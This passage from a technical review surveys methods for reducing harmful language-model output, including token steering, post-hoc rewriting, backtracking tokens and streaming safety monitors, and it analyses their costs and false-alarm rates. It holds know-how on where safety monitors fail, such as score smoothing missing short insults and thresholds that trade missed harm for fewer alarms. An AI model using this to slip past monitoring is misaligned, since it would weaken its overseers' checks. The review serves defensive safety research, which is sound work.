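For example, X could be a single number instead of a whole prompt, with a toxicity of 0.8 and μ = 0.1. If the change U = +1 lowers the toxicity to 0.70 and U = −1 raises it to 0.85, the two terms are −1 and −0.5. Their average is −0.75, which means toxicity falls as X increases, so the system increases X.

GPT-2 Large gave these results on 1,199 challenging prompts, with three continuations of 20 tokens each at a temperature of 0.1:

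| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.25 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

TIDE matches RAD's expected maximum toxicity with better fluency. Its toxicity probability of 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the search continues until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and Perspective also gives the final score. At such a low temperature, the model writes almost the same text each time, so the final completion closely resembles one that has already passed. Saglam and Kalogerias also report lower toxicity than the competing methods at similar perplexity when Detoxify gives the final score, so TIDE's low toxicity is unlikely to come only from quirks of Perspective.

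SASA hardly works here, although it did well in its own paper. A low temperature makes the most likely token so dominant that SASA's small adjustments seldom change which token is chosen.

TIDE makes a single early intervention only in its final run. With 16 random changes per step, the number used for Llama 3.1 8B, three search steps require about 50 completions. The search took up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for RAD. TIDE therefore combines an early change with evidence from complete drafts, which best-of-n also uses. A useful control would be to try 50 random changes to the embeddings and keep the least toxic result. Without it, the experiment can't show how much the estimated direction contributes.

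### Does the hidden state or the text carry the effect?

Zhu and Zhu suggest two explanations for why brief steering has a lasting effect. It may alter the internal state stored in the key-value cache, which the model keeps using. Or it may change the first few words, and the model then continues from them. Their experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because steering at the end of the prompt changes both the cached state and the first words.

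An experiment without hidden-state steering shows how much the text already written can by itself affect the rest of an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had a version of Llama 3 8B trained on human preferences write the first t tokens of an answer. An earlier version, without that training, wrote the rest. The earlier version computes its own hidden states, so it receives only text from the trained model.

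The researchers scored answers to 1,000 instructions with a reward model and measured the KL divergence from the earlier version. Switching models after t tokens gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than blending both models' probabilities at every token. The divergence stops growing after the switch by construction, so the informative result is that the reward stayed high.

In a variant, the trained model chose a token only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. This also performed better than blending at every token. It resembles selective steering because the trained model can be used at any step, but both models have to run at every step to detect the difference.

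The "early" tokens here can make up a large part of the answer. On one dataset, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each answer was slightly more accurate than one trained on complete answers (76.4% and 75.9%), but training on only the first quarter reduced accuracy to 69.9%. Qi and colleagues also measured general preferences rather than toxicity. Their results make it plausible that a good opening does much to make the whole answer good, but they don't suggest that one token is enough.

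Some evidence favours the internal state as the explanation. TIDE's altered embeddings still correspond to the same prompt tokens, so rereading the prompt's text could not reproduce the effect. But the completion also changes, and from its second token onwards the new text may contribute to the effect. In one of Xie's tests, steering a model towards JSON, a data format, made every answer begin with "fastjson". Adding this word to the prompt instead worked less well, so steering did more than supply an opening word. But Xie steered every token in that test, so it isn't evidence of a lasting effect.

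To separate the explanations, an experimenter could combine openings and internal states from different runs. The model would first answer each prompt twice, once with a push at the last prompt token and once without. The experimenter would then set up four starting points and let the model continue from each without further steering:

| Opening words | Last prompt token in the cache | What the result measures |
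|---|---|---|
| From the steered run | Steered | Text and state together |
| From the steered run | Unsteered | Text alone |
| From the unsteered run | Steered | State alone |
| From the unsteered run | Unsteered | Baseline |

In each case, the model has to process the opening words again after the chosen version of the prompt, because their stored keys and values would otherwise reflect the wrong run. Repeating the test with openings of 1, 10 and 100 tokens would show whether the effect depends less on the state and more on the text as the answer grows.

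For refusals, the text alone will probably be enough. Answer formats allow a clearer test because the opening can include all the reasoning up to the last line. If steering a prompt token still changes the format when the reasoning is copied from the unsteered run, the effect must have travelled through the cache. If it doesn't, the steered model's reasoning must have contained some hint of the format.

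## Experiments that correct text after it is written

A method that edits finished text doesn't have to predict how the text will end. But other parts of the answer may already depend on the harmful part, so removing it can leave them incomplete or unclear.

Suppose a long answer about baking contains this passage:

1. The yeast in your dough is dead.
2. Yeast dies at about 60 °C.
3. Only an idiot would pour boiling water on it.
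4. That's why you have to start again, this time with lukewarm water.
5. Sorry for being rude, but you did ask.

Only sentence 3 is abusive, but it also explains what went wrong. Sentence 4 refers back to it, and sentence 5 apologises for it.

### Three ways to edit a finished answer

An editor can replace the whole answer with a refusal, repair only the harmful span, or rewrite everything:

| Edit | Result | What goes wrong |
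|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | All the baking advice is gone |
| Repair of two words | "Only a beginner would pour boiling water on it." | Sentence 5 apologises for an insult the reader can't find |
| Deletion of sentence 3 | The other four sentences stay | The reader never learns about the boiling water, and the apology remains |
| Complete rewrite | "Boiling water killed your yeast. Start again with lukewarm water." | The figure of 60 °C is gone |

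A refusal requires only a classifier that recognises harmful answers. Repairing a harmful span also requires finding it, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, including sentences that no longer make sense after the repair. A complete rewrite can fix those sentences, but it could introduce errors anywhere in the text. In a long answer, a second model might change an oven temperature while removing an insult.

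### Finding and replacing single words

In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) use an expert model and an anti-expert model, as in DExperts, but apply them to finished sentences to find harmful words. Both are versions of BART, a model that fills gaps in a text using the words on either side. The researchers trained the expert on a million nontoxic comments and the anti-expert on 100,000 toxic ones.

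MaRCo hides one token at a time and compares the probabilities P⁺ and P⁻ that the expert and the anti-expert give to the possible fillers:

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺)

MaRCo masks every token for which the distance d between the expert's and anti-expert's predictions exceeds a chosen multiple of the sentence's average. In "What a donkey you are", suppose the expert gives "darling" a probability of 0.8 and "donkey" 0.2 in the third position, and the anti-expert gives them the reverse. Then d is 0.83 for "donkey". If d is 0.01 for each of the other four words, "donkey" has nearly five times the average distance.

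It then writes the sentence again, token by token, with the logits

z + α₁ z⁺ − α₂ z⁻

The original model, which supplies z, takes the unmasked sentence as input and tends to copy it. The expert and the anti-expert take the masked version. If their predictions differ enough at a masked position, a new word replaces the original. Otherwise the original word returns, so masking a harmless word need not change it. MaRCo works with the complete sentence, whereas DExperts acts during decoding and can't take into account whether "What a donkey you are" will end in "riding".

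One test used 298 quotes from a blog about microaggressions, which are slights that often contain no rude words. CondBERT, an older method, replaces words that a toxicity classifier associates with toxic text, while ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence. BERTScore measures how similar a rewrite is in meaning to the original, with a maximum of 1.

| Version | Toxicity | BERTScore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
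| Original | 0.272 | – | 70.2 |
| CondBERT | 0.148 | 0.964 | 88.7 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.172 | 0.929 | 120.8 |
| MaRCo | 0.141 | 0.954 | 39.1 |

MaRCo roughly halved toxicity and did about as well on two other datasets. Human raters chose its version as less toxic about twice as often as the alternative. Its advantage in fluency is much less clear. CondBERT's text has more than twice the perplexity of MaRCo's, but raters marked similar shares of their rewrites as ungrammatical, 9.7% for CondBERT and 9.3% for MaRCo.

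A rewrite can also get a high BERTScore even when it changes the meaning substantially. In one example, the speaker hates living somewhere because of the many black people there. MaRCo deletes "black", which turns a racist remark into a complaint about crowds. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that separating toxic from nontoxic meaning is difficult. Any polite version of this sentence would have to change its meaning, because the racism was its point.

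### Scoring a rewrite three times

A rewrite needs separate scores for toxicity, meaning and fluency, because a system can easily do well on any one of them alone. For example, it can preserve an insult's meaning by leaving the text unchanged, or remove the toxicity by replacing the insult with an unrelated polite sentence such as "Thank you for asking."

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes human judgements for 20 systems and nine languages, with 100 toxic sentences per language. Native speakers rated whether each rewrite was fluent and kept the meaning of the original. They also saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more toxic one.

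Competitions need a single number for their rankings. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives the formula from one such contest:

J = fluency × (0.4 · similarity to the original + 0.6 · similarity to a human rewrite) × nontoxicity

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A model for grading translations supplies the fluency score by comparing the output with the original and the human rewrite. With invented scores, the formula works like this:

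| Output | Fluency | Similarity | Nontoxicity | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged insult | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| "Thank you for asking" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| A good rewrite | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the scores exposes the two useless outputs much better than averaging them does. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers Tatar, likewise multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging over sentences. A system that produced each of the useless outputs half the time would get 0.11 this way, but 0.26 if each score were averaged over sentences before multiplying.

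However, an edit can have a good J and still not suit the rest of the text. The datasets that Dan and colleagues review consist mainly of short pairs (ParaDetox has over 10,000), and only a few take the surrounding conversation into account. An editor could repair sentence 3 of the bread answer perfectly and get full marks while leaving the apology in place. Rewriting harmless dialect into standard English might also do well on all three scores.

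### Correcting a complete answer

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small model to edit complete answers to questions. They collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revise the poor ones. They first train Aligner to copy answers unchanged, so that it initially tends to leave text alone. They then train it to produce the revised answer from the question and the original answer.

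Because Aligner reads only text, it also works with models whose hidden states and next-token probabilities are inaccessible. Ji and colleagues tested it on 11 models, including GPT-4. The results are probably net win rates, the measure that the follow-up study on Stream Aligner defines as

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

If a judge prefers the corrected answer 50 times, prefers the original 30 times and calls 20 ties, the net win rate is 20%. An "improvement of 20%" in these studies therefore doesn't mean that the answers are 20% more helpful. The table shows results on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, with correctors of two and seven billion parameters:

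| Model that wrote the answer | Helpfulness, 2B | Harmlessness, 2B | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 22.6% | 65.3% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 | 12.5% | 29.2% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 21.3% | 7.2% | −6.6% | 4.1% |

Aligner helps most when the original answers are bad, as with Alpaca, which has had no safety training. Llama 2 70B Chat's answers are already cautious and leave little to correct. The larger corrector, though still much smaller than Llama 2 70B Chat, made that model's answers less helpful more often than it made them more helpful.

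The 68.9% average gain in helpfulness that the abstract reports for the 7B corrector comes from tests of empathy and dialogue reasoning. The average gain on the two sets of safety questions was 21.9%.

### Correcting each sentence before the next

Stream Aligner moves the correction into the writing process. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, use this loop:

1. The large model reads the question and the corrected answer so far, and writes one more sentence.
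2. A small corrector reads the same text plus the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it.
3. The corrector's version joins the answer, and the large model continues from there.
4. The loop ends when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches its maximum length.

In the bread answer, the corrector would copy sentences 1 and 2 and might turn sentence 3 into "Boiling water would have killed it." The large model then writes the rest from a prefix that doesn't contain the insult, so nothing there prompts an apology, and "That's why" still has something to refer to. However, everything after sentence 3 is new, so good advice that would have followed the insult may never appear, whereas an editor of the finished answer could have kept it.

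To train the corrector, Lou and colleagues had larger models revise single sentences, with instructions to rewrite bad ones, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. For questions and answers, they combined a 2B corrector with Llama 2 70B Chat. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the uncorrected model's answer, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The abstract gives a gain of 41.2% in helpfulness, while the text reports a maximum of 76.1%. Both figures are in the full results, but for different numbers of correction rounds:

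| Rounds | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 73.4% | −23.1% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

The abstract reports the results from round 7, where harmlessness is highest. Helpfulness peaks at round 3 and has almost vanished by round 10. Lou and colleagues attribute this decline to wordy answers. Each round apparently adds a sentence, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more corrections from the effect of a longer answer. GPT-4 also had instructions to watch for verbosity, which would favour short answers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the length fixed and varying how many sentences the corrector may change.

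The harmlessness figures also vary widely between rounds. After one, two and four rounds, GPT-4 judged the corrected answers more harmful than the originals more often than the reverse. A small sample would explain this. The test set had 700 questions, but 700 comparisons can't produce 22.2%, because 155 and 156 out of 700 round to 22.1% and 22.3%. Most of the harmlessness figures equal simple fractions such as 9/25, 1/4 and 2/9, which suggests a few dozen comparisons per round. With 25 comparisons, the standard error of the 36.0% figure would be up to 19 percentage points. Choosing the best of 11 rounds also inflates the result.

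In a variant, the small corrector writes the rest of the answer itself after a few rounds. After three rounds, this variant scored 46.4% for helpfulness and 50.0% for harmlessness, both better than the abstract's figures. Its harmlessness fell to −5.6% in the next round, so the comparison proves little, but it does not support the idea that the safety gain depends on returning corrected sentences to the large model.

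### Was the comparison with Aligner fair?

Lou and colleagues list Aligner at 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues report exactly these figures for the 2B version on HarmfulQA, although the text of *Stream Aligner* describes the comparison as being with the 7B version. The two correctors therefore seem to be the same size, but they were tested on different questions. Stream Aligner's test questions came from either BeaverTails or the related PKU-SafeRLHF, since the paper names both. On BeaverTails, Aligner-2B scored 17.8% for helpfulness and 5.5% for harmlessness.

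The study also doesn't match total computation. With equal model sizes, Stream Aligner took 80% as long per token, but the work per answer also depends on the answer's length, which changes with the number of rounds. The training data differed too. The question-and-answer results therefore don't show whether correcting each sentence is better than correcting the whole answer once.

The evidence from mathematics is better. Lou and colleagues retrained Aligner for this task, then tested both it and Stream Aligner with Llama 3 70B Instruct, using correctors of similar sizes. Stream Aligner improved accuracy more at every size, and its 2B corrector did about as well as a 70B Aligner. This makes sense for mathematics, because an early mistake invalidates the lines that depend on it, whereas an insult may not affect the rest of an answer.

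### Teaching a model to take text back

Backtracking lies between correcting every sentence and editing once at the end. The model writes freely until it produces a special token that discards some of its text. The three methods below differ mainly in how much they discard.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses a reset token that discards the whole attempt. In the bread answer, the reader would lose sentences 1 to 3 and everything before them, and the model would start again. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it can serve as a warning. The backtracking algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues instead continues from the shortened prefix.

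To teach the behaviour, the researchers first fine-tuned models on unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe answer. They then used pairs of outputs to train the models to prefer resetting to continuing when the beginning was unsafe, and to prefer the safe answer to a reset followed by an unsafe answer when the beginning was safe.

Adding resets to the same training lowered the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B. (The abstract gives Llama's starting point as 6.1%, which is Gemma's final figure.) Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

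Llama used the reset token on half of these requests, while the version without resets gave unsafe answers to far fewer of them. Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some resets follow harmless beginnings. In their example, the model resets after the single word "Sure". Much of the benefit may therefore come from reconsidering whether to comply rather than from noticing harmful text. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

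A second experiment compares resetting with a simple one-shot correction. With random sampling, Llama gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of requests without resets and 2.8% with them. When Llama without resets wrote two answers and a classifier chose the safer one, more than 2.8% of the chosen answers were still unsafe. If the two attempts had failed independently, both would have been unsafe only 2.1% of the time, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain requests. Trying again helps less when the second attempt starts from the same prompt, with no sign that the first one failed.

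### Deleting only the harmful passage

Resetting a long answer is wasteful when only one sentence is bad, so *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to replace just the harmful passage. The model produces a backtracking token, repeats the passage exactly, produces a replacement token, and writes a safe version before it continues. Separate tokens for racism, sexism and other categories let developers adjust each kind of correction.

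In the main test, an attacker supplies the beginning of an answer that starts well and then turns harmful. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of 100 cases, a version with resets in 45%, and BSAFE in 9%. But the researchers built this test much as they built BSAFE's training data, which gives BSAFE an advantage. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of 300 harmful requests, BSAFE also cut the rate of harmful responses from 61.0% to 5.7%.

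A later comparison by an overlapping team suggests that BSAFE made the model less useful in chat, a problem that its nearly unchanged scores on two mathematics tests could not reveal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 judge answers to chat prompts. A model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They blame generic, low-quality answers in the training data.

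Their new method, RLBF, replaces the repeated passage with two tokens, one for the type of harm and one for the number of tokens to delete. If sentence 3 of the bread answer has ten tokens, the model finishes it, outputs "delete ten", and continues. A program outside the model removes those ten tokens from the output.

For training, the researchers take a good answer from the model itself and insert a harmful passage. This tells them exactly what to delete and how the answer should continue. Models trained on such data won 49.4% of the quality comparisons, practically a tie. In a second stage, the model writes its own answers, and another language model acts as a critic and sets the reward:

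| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in the answer | −1 |

These numbers determine how readily the model should delete text. Let p be the probability that the critic will classify a passage as harmful, and suppose the rest of the answer is safe and every replacement succeeds. Deleting the passage scores p − 0.5(1 − p) on average and keeping it scores (1 − p) − p, so deletion is better once p exceeds about 43%. A developer who worries more about losing harmless text could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for unnecessary deletions.

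The rewards for "continues well" also require coherent text. This requirement matters because the deleted words stay in the model's context here too. Without it, the model might delete an insult and then apologise for it, which would confuse a reader who never saw the insult.

| Method and model | Test | Harmful outputs | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests | 5.2% → 1.5% | MT-Bench 6.68 → 7.12 |
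| BSAFE, Gemma 2 9B | Harmful beginnings | 52% → 9% | MATH 35.4% → 35.4% |
| RLBF, Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests | 28% → 2% | MATH 35.4% → 35.6% |
| RLBF, Gemma 2 9B | Harmful text inserted mid-answer | 75% → 3% | As above |

The three methods were tested too differently to rank, but all of them greatly reduce harmful output. RLBF's scores on general-knowledge and reasoning exams also stayed level, though such exams would hardly show whether a model occasionally deletes a harmless sentence from a long answer.

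Sel, Keshava and colleagues also switched off parts of RLBF. On harmful requests, a small model with full backtracking gave harmful answers 1% of the time. The rate rose to 7% when the researchers blocked backtracking in the middle of the answer, and to 18% when they blocked it altogether. So most of the benefit on these requests came from backtracking near the beginning or end.

These methods depend on the writing model to detect its own mistakes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a separate guardrail model instead. The guardrail checks the text each time the writer completes a claim, and can send the writer back to the previous claim to sample a different continuation. A claim is a sensible unit to check because a fragment such as "Yeast dies at" is not yet safe or unsafe.

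### Judging the whole text

The essay about noisy neighbours might pass every sentence-by-sentence check, but an editor who reads it to the end can recognise its hostile message.

An editor that sees the complete text can also keep harmless passages that look harmful on their own. For example, a story may contain the line "You're worthless" and end with the victim proving the bully wrong. An editor that has read the ending can keep the insult, whereas a corrector that removes it as soon as it appears takes away the reason for the ending.

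The experiments barely test this advantage. MaRCo's examples and the detoxification contests use mostly short texts, and Aligner's safety tests use harmful questions, where the danger is usually obvious from the request. A better test would include long texts whose harm lies in the overall argument, and harmless texts that quote abuse to condemn it.

### Text and actions that can't be taken back

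Even a well-judged edit comes too late if the reader has already seen the insult it removes. RLBF's output program therefore holds back a small buffer of tokens, but this protects the reader only if the buffer is at least as long as the deleted passage. Aligner avoids the problem by showing nothing until the whole answer is ready.

Correcting text after it is written is more limited for agents, systems in which a model can take actions such as sending an email or transferring money. Rewriting the transcript doesn't reverse a transfer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore applies backtracking while the model is still writing the command. If an argument such as the recipient's account breaks a rule, the system deletes the text back to the last acceptable part and has the model try again before the command runs.

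## Measurements of what repeated intervention costs

A per-step method repeats its work for every token, so even a tiny delay occurs hundreds of times in one answer. Finished text is edited only once, but the check before the edit may need a second model, and a rewrite can take as long as the original answer. Both approaches also make mistakes on harmless text, which can be a bigger problem than the computing time.

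### Running time by mechanism

The per-step methods that add the least computation do a little arithmetic on hidden states that the model has already computed. When Singh and colleagues removed the toxic part of the last hidden state at every step, Mistral-7B's average time per token rose from 0.01645 to 0.01694 seconds, or about 3%. On GPT-2 Medium it rose by 6%. The increase was about half a millisecond on all four models they timed, although Mistral-7B is about 20 times as large as GPT-2 Medium. Removing the toxic part takes well under 1% as many multiplications as running Mistral-7B itself, so most of the delay is probably the fixed time needed to start extra operations on the GPU, which better engineering could reduce. Singh and colleagues don't name the GPU, and they left out the first token of each answer, which takes longer because the model has to process the prompt.

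A same-pass monitor adds about the same overhead. *AERIC* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered 63 harmful requests with up to 64 tokens each, on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada GPU. The comparison included two guard models, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, which had to reread the prompt and the answer so far after every eight tokens.

| Monitor | When it runs | Average time per answer | Increase |
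|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.16 s | – |
| AERIC | Every token, on existing hidden states | 1.19 s | 2.34% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | Every token, as a separate model | 2.09 s | 79.40% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Every eight tokens, from the beginning | 3.03 s | 158.73% |
| WildGuard-7B | Every eight tokens, from the beginning | 3.69 s | 216.74% |

ShieldGemma and WildGuard, the two guards at the bottom, are slow because they run so often. Each ran at most eight times per answer, so one ShieldGemma check took at least 0.23 seconds on average and one WildGuard check at least 0.32 seconds. A single check at the end would have made these short answers take roughly a quarter longer, with a much smaller proportional increase for a long one. The model kept writing after an alarm in this test, so the figures exclude any time a service would save by stopping early.

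The gap in memory use is similar. AERIC stores about 6 MiB for Qwen3-8B, while a guard model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

Studies of steering methods also differ widely in how they report running time. Xiao and colleagues measured how long LLaMA-30B took to write 128 tokens on a server with six A100 GPUs. Ko and colleagues give the total hours for their decoding runs on older V100 GPUs.

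| Method | Model | Without steering | With steering | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGRE, first stage only | LLaMA-30B | 8.14 s | 8.20 s | 0.7% |
| ARGRE, both stages | LLaMA-30B | 8.14 s | 9.30 s | 14% |
| GenARM | LLaMA-30B | 8.14 s | 18.94 s | 133% |
| Re-Control | LLaMA-30B | 8.14 s | 58.69 s | 621% |
| SASA | Llama-2-7B | 2.9 h | 3.1 h | 7% |
| RAD | Llama-2-7B | 2.9 h | 5.6 h | 93% |
| SASA | GPT-2 Large | 2.1 h | 2.9 h | 38% |
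| RAD | GPT-2 Large | 2.1 h | 5.5 h | 162% |

Re-Control, an older method that edits hidden states, is the slowest because it takes about 200 gradient steps at every token. ARGRE takes five, which account for 95% of the time it adds. A developer who cares about speed could leave out these steps, since ARGRE's first stage alone reduced toxicity nearly as much. The first stage adds 0.06 seconds, which is hard to distinguish from measurement noise. Even ProFS, which edits the weights in advance and should add nothing at run time, took 0.04 seconds longer than the original model.

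(Xiao and colleagues' abstract says that ARGRE cuts inference time by 47.58%. That is a comparison with GenARM, not with the unsteered model, and their own timings give 51%.)

GenARM and RAD both use a reward model at every step, and they increase the running time by roughly a factor of two or more. Ko and colleagues may have overstated RAD's running time, because they did not reuse earlier computations, which RAD's design allows. SASA needs no second model, but it needs a hidden state for every candidate token. It can probably keep the extra time low by processing the candidates together and keeping the result for the one the sampler picks. This takes memory, and on Llama-2-7B SASA used 17.3 GB, compared with 16.7 GB for RAD and 15.5 GB for plain decoding.

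The percentages come from different models, GPUs and software, so small differences between studies mean little. But the gap between reusing the model's own hidden states and running a second model is too large to be explained by differences in setup.

### The break-even point

A simple formula compares steering every token with editing once. Let L be the length of the answer in tokens, a the time that steering adds per token, c the time for one check of the finished answer, q the share of answers that the check sends for rewriting, and R the time for a rewrite. The average extra time per answer is then

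steering: L · a

editing: c + q · R

The two are equal when

q = (L · a − c) / R

If the check flags a larger share of answers than this, steering is faster on average.

For a 300-token answer at Mistral-7B's speed, the projection adds 300 × 0.00049 seconds, or 0.15 seconds. Rewriting the whole answer with the same model at the same length takes 300 × 0.01645 seconds, or 4.9 seconds. The table also applies percentages measured on other models for two slower methods to Mistral-7B, so those results are only a rough guide.

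| Steering method | Extra time for 300 tokens | Break-even share, free check | Break-even share, 0.3-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (3%) | 0.15 s | 3% | None: the check alone costs more |
| ARGRE, both stages (14%) | 0.70 s | 14% | 8% |
| RAD (93%) | 4.6 s | 93% | 87% |

An edit therefore takes much less compute than steering with a second model unless nearly every answer needs rewriting. An edit can take as little compute as a projection only if the check adds almost none, as it would with a probe that reads the model's last hidden state.

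False alarms also count towards q. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the check catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It then sends about 28 answers (2.8%) for rewriting, just below the break-even share for a projection with a check that adds no time. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers, it sends 6.7% of all answers for rewriting, and editing takes more than twice as long as steering.

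When replacing one 20-token sentence is enough to repair the output, the repair takes about 0.33 seconds. If checking takes no time, this raises the break-even share from 3% to 45%.

Selective steering saves almost no time when the steering itself is this fast. The system still has to check every token to determine which to steer, and AERIC's monitoring takes about as long per token as Singh and colleagues' projection. The advantage of selective steering is in fluency. However, a fast monitor saves a lot of time if it is used to decide when to call a slow model.

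### The wait for the first words

Average computing time doesn't measure how long a reader waits. With steering, the first words appear almost immediately and the last ones appear 0.15 seconds later than they would without it. If a service shows nothing until it has checked the complete answer, the reader waits 4.9 seconds just for the model to generate the answer. An answer that needs a complete rewrite takes about ten seconds to appear.

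Holding back one sentence at a time is a compromise. The model writes a 20-token sentence in 0.33 seconds, and a guard as fast as WildGuard in the AERIC test could check it while the model writes the next one, provided the guard has its own GPU. The reader would wait about two thirds of a second for the first sentence. But the guard would run 15 times in a 300-token answer and use nearly five seconds of computing time in total, although most of that would not add to the reader's wait.

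A wait of five or ten seconds could well matter more than the amount of computation in a chatbot, but it makes little difference for a report that nobody reads until it is finished.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor that checks every token raises a false alarm at 0.1% of harmless tokens, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

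1 − 0.999^n

| Steps | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To keep the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless 300-step answer at 1%, the monitor could make only one error in about 30,000 steps. A single check of the finished answer with a 0.1% error rate would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless answers, regardless of their length.

Errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, because the hidden states reflect almost the same text. In "Kill the process before you restart the server", a monitor that wrongly flags "Kill" will probably also flag "the" and perhaps "process", so false alarms come in runs. If 0.1% of tokens still set off the alarm, but in runs of ten, a run begins at only one token in 10,000, and a 300-token answer has a 3% chance of containing one. If the monitor misjudged every token of some answers and no token of the others,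 the chance would be 0.1%. The per-token error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many harmless answers a monitor will interrupt.

Errors still accumulate over repeated checks. The classifier that Li, Sheng and colleagues tested passed far fewer harmless responses when it judged growing prefixes than when it judged whole texts. Some errors also occur only on prefixes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass", which may set off a toxicity classifier. A monitor that reads each prefix could encounter the same fragment while the model is generating "assignment".

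### Smoothing the scores

One remedy is to average the monitor's scores over several tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic probe for detecting answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they average its scores over the last 16 tokens. In deployment, they instead use a running average like AERIC's, which requires storing only one number.

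In an invented example, ordinary tokens score −2 and an alarm goes off when the 16-token average rises above zero. A single token scoring +10 raises the average only to −1.25, so there is no alarm. If the text turns harmful and every token from then on scores +2, the average passes zero at the ninth harmful token.

However, smoothing can miss a short insult, because two tokens at +10 and fourteen at −2 still average −0.5. It therefore works better for harm that continues for several sentences, such as instructions for making a weapon, than for a single abusive word in an otherwise harmless answer.

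Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training loss, because their labels apply to a whole exchange (the user's request and the model's answer). If two answers share a harmless beginning and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on that beginning. This is an accurate forecast of how the answer will end, but a service that blocks text based on it would interrupt many answers before anything harmful had appeared.

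They therefore weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_t is the smoothed score and the sum runs over the answer. If the scores are −3, −3 and 2, the last token receives 99% of the weight. In a harmful answer, the probe can rate the harmless beginning as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the token with the most confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block the rest.

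Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe by setting each one to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. Smoothing and the weighted loss each reduced the number of harmful exchanges the probe missed, and combining them reduced it most.

In AERIC, the amount of smoothing hardly affected how well the monitor ranked complete answers. When the weight of the newest token varied from 0.1 to 0.7, the AUROC on DiaSafety stayed between 0.710 and 0.720. This test used the score at the end of each answer, so it can't measure how many false alarms smoothing prevents during generation.

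### Setting the threshold on whole answers

Developers can avoid guessing how errors accumulate by running the monitor on complete harmless answers and counting how many ever set it off. AERIC's threshold came from this procedure, and the choice of limit made a considerable difference:

| Model | Limit on safe answers flagged | Harmful answers flagged within 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 77% |
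| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10% | 79% |

Halving the false alarms meant missing another 11 to 13 of every 100 harmful answers in the first 16 tokens. The procedure accounts for correlated errors automatically because it counts answers rather than tokens, but the test answers have to resemble those in use, in length as well as subject. A threshold set on short answers will probably be too sensitive for long ones, which give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm.

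The right limit depends on what happens after an alarm, which AERIC does not specify. Even 5% is far too high if an alarm ends the conversation.

### Classifiers in production

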